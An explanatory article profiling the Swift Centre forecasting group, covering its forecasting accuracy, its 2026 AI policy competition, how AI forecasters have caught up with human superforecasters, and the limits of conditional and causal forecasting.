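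The centre has not added the outcomes to its page. AI models have since scored far above 30% on Cybench, but the forecast depended on what the leaderboard showed by the deadline. On the main question, any official count from 276 to 431 would fall within the panel's range, so a single year's figure could be evidence against the forecast but could hardly confirm it.

### A score on 13 questions

The centre reportedly had an overall Brier score of 0.115 on 13 resolved questions in a 2025 review, with a miss on liquefied gas. The score needs some caution because it comes second-hand through the Longterm Wiki, a reference site that has errors in Story's biography.

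If the figure uses the simple scale, it is the score a forecaster would get by always saying 87% and being right 87% of the time. The best superforecasters in Kokotajlo's account scored roughly 0.066 on that scale. The centre's score would then be good but not exceptional if its questions were about as hard as the tournament's, which there is no way to tell.

Thirteen questions are in any case too few to judge the centre's accuracy with much confidence. A forecaster who always says 87% and is right 87% of the time in the long run would score 0.07 with one miss in 13 and 0.19 with three. Through luck alone, this forecaster would have no misses about 16% of the time and three or more about 24% of the time. A single miss at 90% confidence adds 0.06 to the average, more than half of the centre's total, so the gas question alone could have made the difference between an excellent year and a decent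 one.

The October 2022 article contains ten forecasts with known outcomes, which allow a rough check of the panel's accuracy. They are the forecasts for the seven events in the table and the nuclear question, plus a 5% chance that Volodymyr Zelenskyy would leave office and a 15% chance of a coup attempt against Putin. None of the ten events happened. The panel's average score is 0.114, almost identical to the 2025 figure, and the Sievierodonetsk forecast accounts for nearly half of it.

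But anyone who had said 0% to everything would have gotten a perfect score of zero. Six of the ten questions also depended on whether Ukraine's advance would continue, so they were closer to one test than to six. If the 13 questions from 2025 also clustered around a few topics, they provide less information than 13 unrelated questions would.

Distinguishing a forecaster with a true score of 0.115 from one with a true score of 0.145 would take more than 250 independent questions, about half as many as the Good Judgment Project asked in four years. Far fewer would be enough if a second panel answered the same questions, because both panels would then have the same luck with how events turned out.

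## What does he do now, and what part does AI play in it?

As of April 2026, Story was the founder and director of the Swift Centre. He runs it with James Newport, its executive director. Newport is a former Treasury official who worked on Britain's economic response to the war in Ukraine. He has also been head of policy at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI.

How the two men divide the work is not on record, but Newport writes about his part. He says he has led projects with the UK government and Google DeepMind, and on the risks of AI. In 2026 he also ran the centre's AI policy competition.

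Story posts on X as @MWStory. He complained there about unused forecasts in January 2022, when it was still Twitter, and published his longer essay against in-house tournaments on Substack. His interview with Robert de Neufville came out on 1 December 2023, according to de Neufville's newsletter *Telling the Future*. His quotations in City AM are about ten years old.

These pieces are mainly about how people forecast and who uses the results. Story may well have discussed AI on X, but a dated statement of his own on AI progress, risk or policy is hard to find. The centre's AI forecasts come from its panels and the policy arguments from Newport, so neither shows what Story thinks.

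### Forecasts about AI

The centre's forecasters contributed predictions to *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind. The company's researchers tested early Gemini models for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people, breaking into computers and spreading copies of themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous abilities. These tests only measure current models, so forecasts help a developer estimate how long it has to prepare for the next ones.

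Those models are long obsolete. By July 2026, Google DeepMind had its own AI forecaster, which did about as well as superforecasters on a public benchmark. Toby Shevlane, one of the paper's authors, had founded Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters.

In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched its AI Policy Challenge, a competition to turn forecasts into advice for ministers. The centre's panel supplied five forecasts, with reasons, for the following 18 to 24 months. They covered how independently AI agents could work, job changes in British finance and IT, a possible crash in AI investments, G20 decisions on weapons that operate without human control, and biological threats that language models might help create.

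Each entrant chose one forecast and wrote to the relevant Secretary of State. They could offer up to three options, including doing nothing, and had to recommend one after setting out the risks, the costs and how the government would carry it out. Entrants who disagreed with the forecast could say so if they explained why. Newport kept the template to four pages because, he wrote, an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

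The competition drew 29 entries, graded by judges from Britain and the United States with experience in fields such as energy, national security and the armed forces. Newport announced the results for the Swift Centre and picked out four entries, on India's exposure to a crash in AI chips, British policy on autonomous weapons, offensive hacking by AI, and deaths from outbreaks linked to language models. He did not give the judges' marks or say what they had learned from the entries.

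Newport said more about why he held the contest. He divides government decision-making into eight steps, from noticing a problem to drafting a law. He argues that most AI safety work goes into the first two steps, finding problems and publicising them. He says he has had great success skipping ahead and giving officials finished advice or a drafted law, because an idea can get lost or misunderstood each time one group passes it to another.

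He also observes that think tanks often owe their influence to friends in power rather than to good reports. That is a problem for his own method, since a former Treasury official can get a draft in front of a decision maker more easily than most of his entrants can. Newport promised to help the best entrants do this, but it had not happened when he announced the results, so the competition had not yet passed Story's test of changing somebody's plans.

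### Forecasts by AI

While the centre was forecasting AI, AI systems were catching up with the kind of forecasters it employs. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

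The top system came from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and filters out anything irrelevant or stale. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. The human forecasters on a Swift Centre panel go through much the same steps.

The economist Tim Harford, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. A perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always says 50% would score 50. His examples fit the formula

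index = 100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the simple Brier score. The superforecasters' 68.9 then corresponds to a Brier score of 0.0967 and the best AI's 68.8 to 0.0973, while ordinary people come out at about 0.138. The centre's own reported score of 0.115 can't be placed on this scale, because its panel answered different questions.

Some ForecastBench questions come automatically from data series such as share prices, and AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often call for judgement about one-off events. In July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these as well, which no AI had done before.

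The forecasting site Metaculus runs a stricter contest, in which a team of ten experienced human forecasters, called Pros, answers the same questions as the bots over the same period. Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The scoring is logarithmic, so a team that trails by 20 points on a yes-or-no question gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the other team did.

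| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots closed nearly the whole gap in under a year. The two sides may still not be equal, since Metaculus's 95% range for spring runs from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. That spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no ones, though the samples were small.

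The best individual human forecasters also remain hard to beat. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 trailed the Pros by 12 points, so a buyer still has to know which AI forecasters are good.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually on one leaderboard. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer cup with 661 points to the runner-up's 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reports these interim standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that finished third in the spring cup, but he is cautious about such results and compares them to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could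 not compete with the best people.

### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, Story's former employer, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters' scores date from July 2024, when they answered a different set of questions, mostly alone and with little updating. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

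Good Judgment also says that the questions are not ones decision makers ask. One example is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Story had made the same complaint about tournaments, and scoring better on such questions does not resolve it.

A further worry is that the models may copy market prices. When the institute showed an older model, GPT-4.5, the market's price for a question, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment says nobody has examined whether today's leading systems do something similar. It contrasts them with its own forecasters, who put the chance of an American interest-rate cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of the low 90s improves the simple Brier score on one question by less than 0.01.

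These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, though they come from a company that sells human forecasts. They apply less to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots face the same new questions. Good Judgment cited that contest to support its case, saying the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every round. That was true of several earlier rounds, but the lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

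### What is left to sell

An AI forecaster answers in minutes, while Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. He also estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so customers may soon be able to get a good probability from software they already have. A business like the Swift Centre will find it hard to charge much for a probability alone.

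The Swift Centre could still charge for the process of forecasting. Harford argues that working through a forecast is useful in itself, because it makes experts and decision makers think about the future together in a structured way. He compares someone who gets the number from a machine to a student who has a chatbot write an essay and misses the thinking. He also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Both points favour the centre's workshops over its published forecasts.

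De Neufville is less sure that people will keep this part of the work. He writes that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that, and that AI can answer such questions in detail when a human panel would be too slow and expensive. He thinks this could make forecasting "a tool everyone can use".

Good Judgment has settled on using AI for everything from writing questions to drafting reports, while keeping people involved in all its work for clients. Neither Story nor the Swift Centre is known to have responded. The centre advertised the forecasts for its 2026 competition as the work of its professional team.

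### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasting, the centre's speciality, is one area where people probably still outperform AI. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before his November 2026 article. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the conditional ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions but would gradually improve, and they expected results from a new test within a few months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer customers conditional forecasts.

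A government usually needs an even harder kind of prediction. Newport describes policy as a prediction of what is likely to happen and a prediction of how an intervention would change that. The second is a claim about cause, which an ordinary conditional forecast can get badly wrong.

Suppose a minister can order emergency security checks to prevent a cyberattack. The intelligence is alarming half the time. The minister orders checks in 80% of the alarming cases and 20% of the calm ones.

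| Intelligence | Chance of attack with checks | Chance of attack without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 5% | 10% |

Checks lower the chance of an attack from 40% to 30% when the intelligence is alarming, and from 10% to 5% when it is calm. But the intelligence is alarming in 80% of the cases where the minister orders checks and in only 20% of the cases where the minister doesn't. A correct forecast of an attack is therefore 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% with checks and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% without. A minister who reads these two numbers as cause and effect will conclude that the checks make an attack more likely. To find their real effect, the forecaster must use the same mix of alarming and calm intelligence in both calculations. With half of each, the chance of an attack is 17.5% with checks and 25% without.

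A human panel can do this with one background factor, but ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many to ask fifteen people to forecast. An AI forecaster could forecast them all for only somewhat more money. Alexander reports that at least one company is trying something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

The method is hard to test because no one can rerun history. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the experiment could show how much accuracy AI forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones.

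Both people and AI systems have struggled to predict AI progress, the subject of the centre's work for Google DeepMind. Alexander writes that the best forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, before the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. One such miss could be bad luck, and some experts deny that there is a general problem, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a shared bias, like the one Story used to correct in his colleagues' forecasts about Russia.
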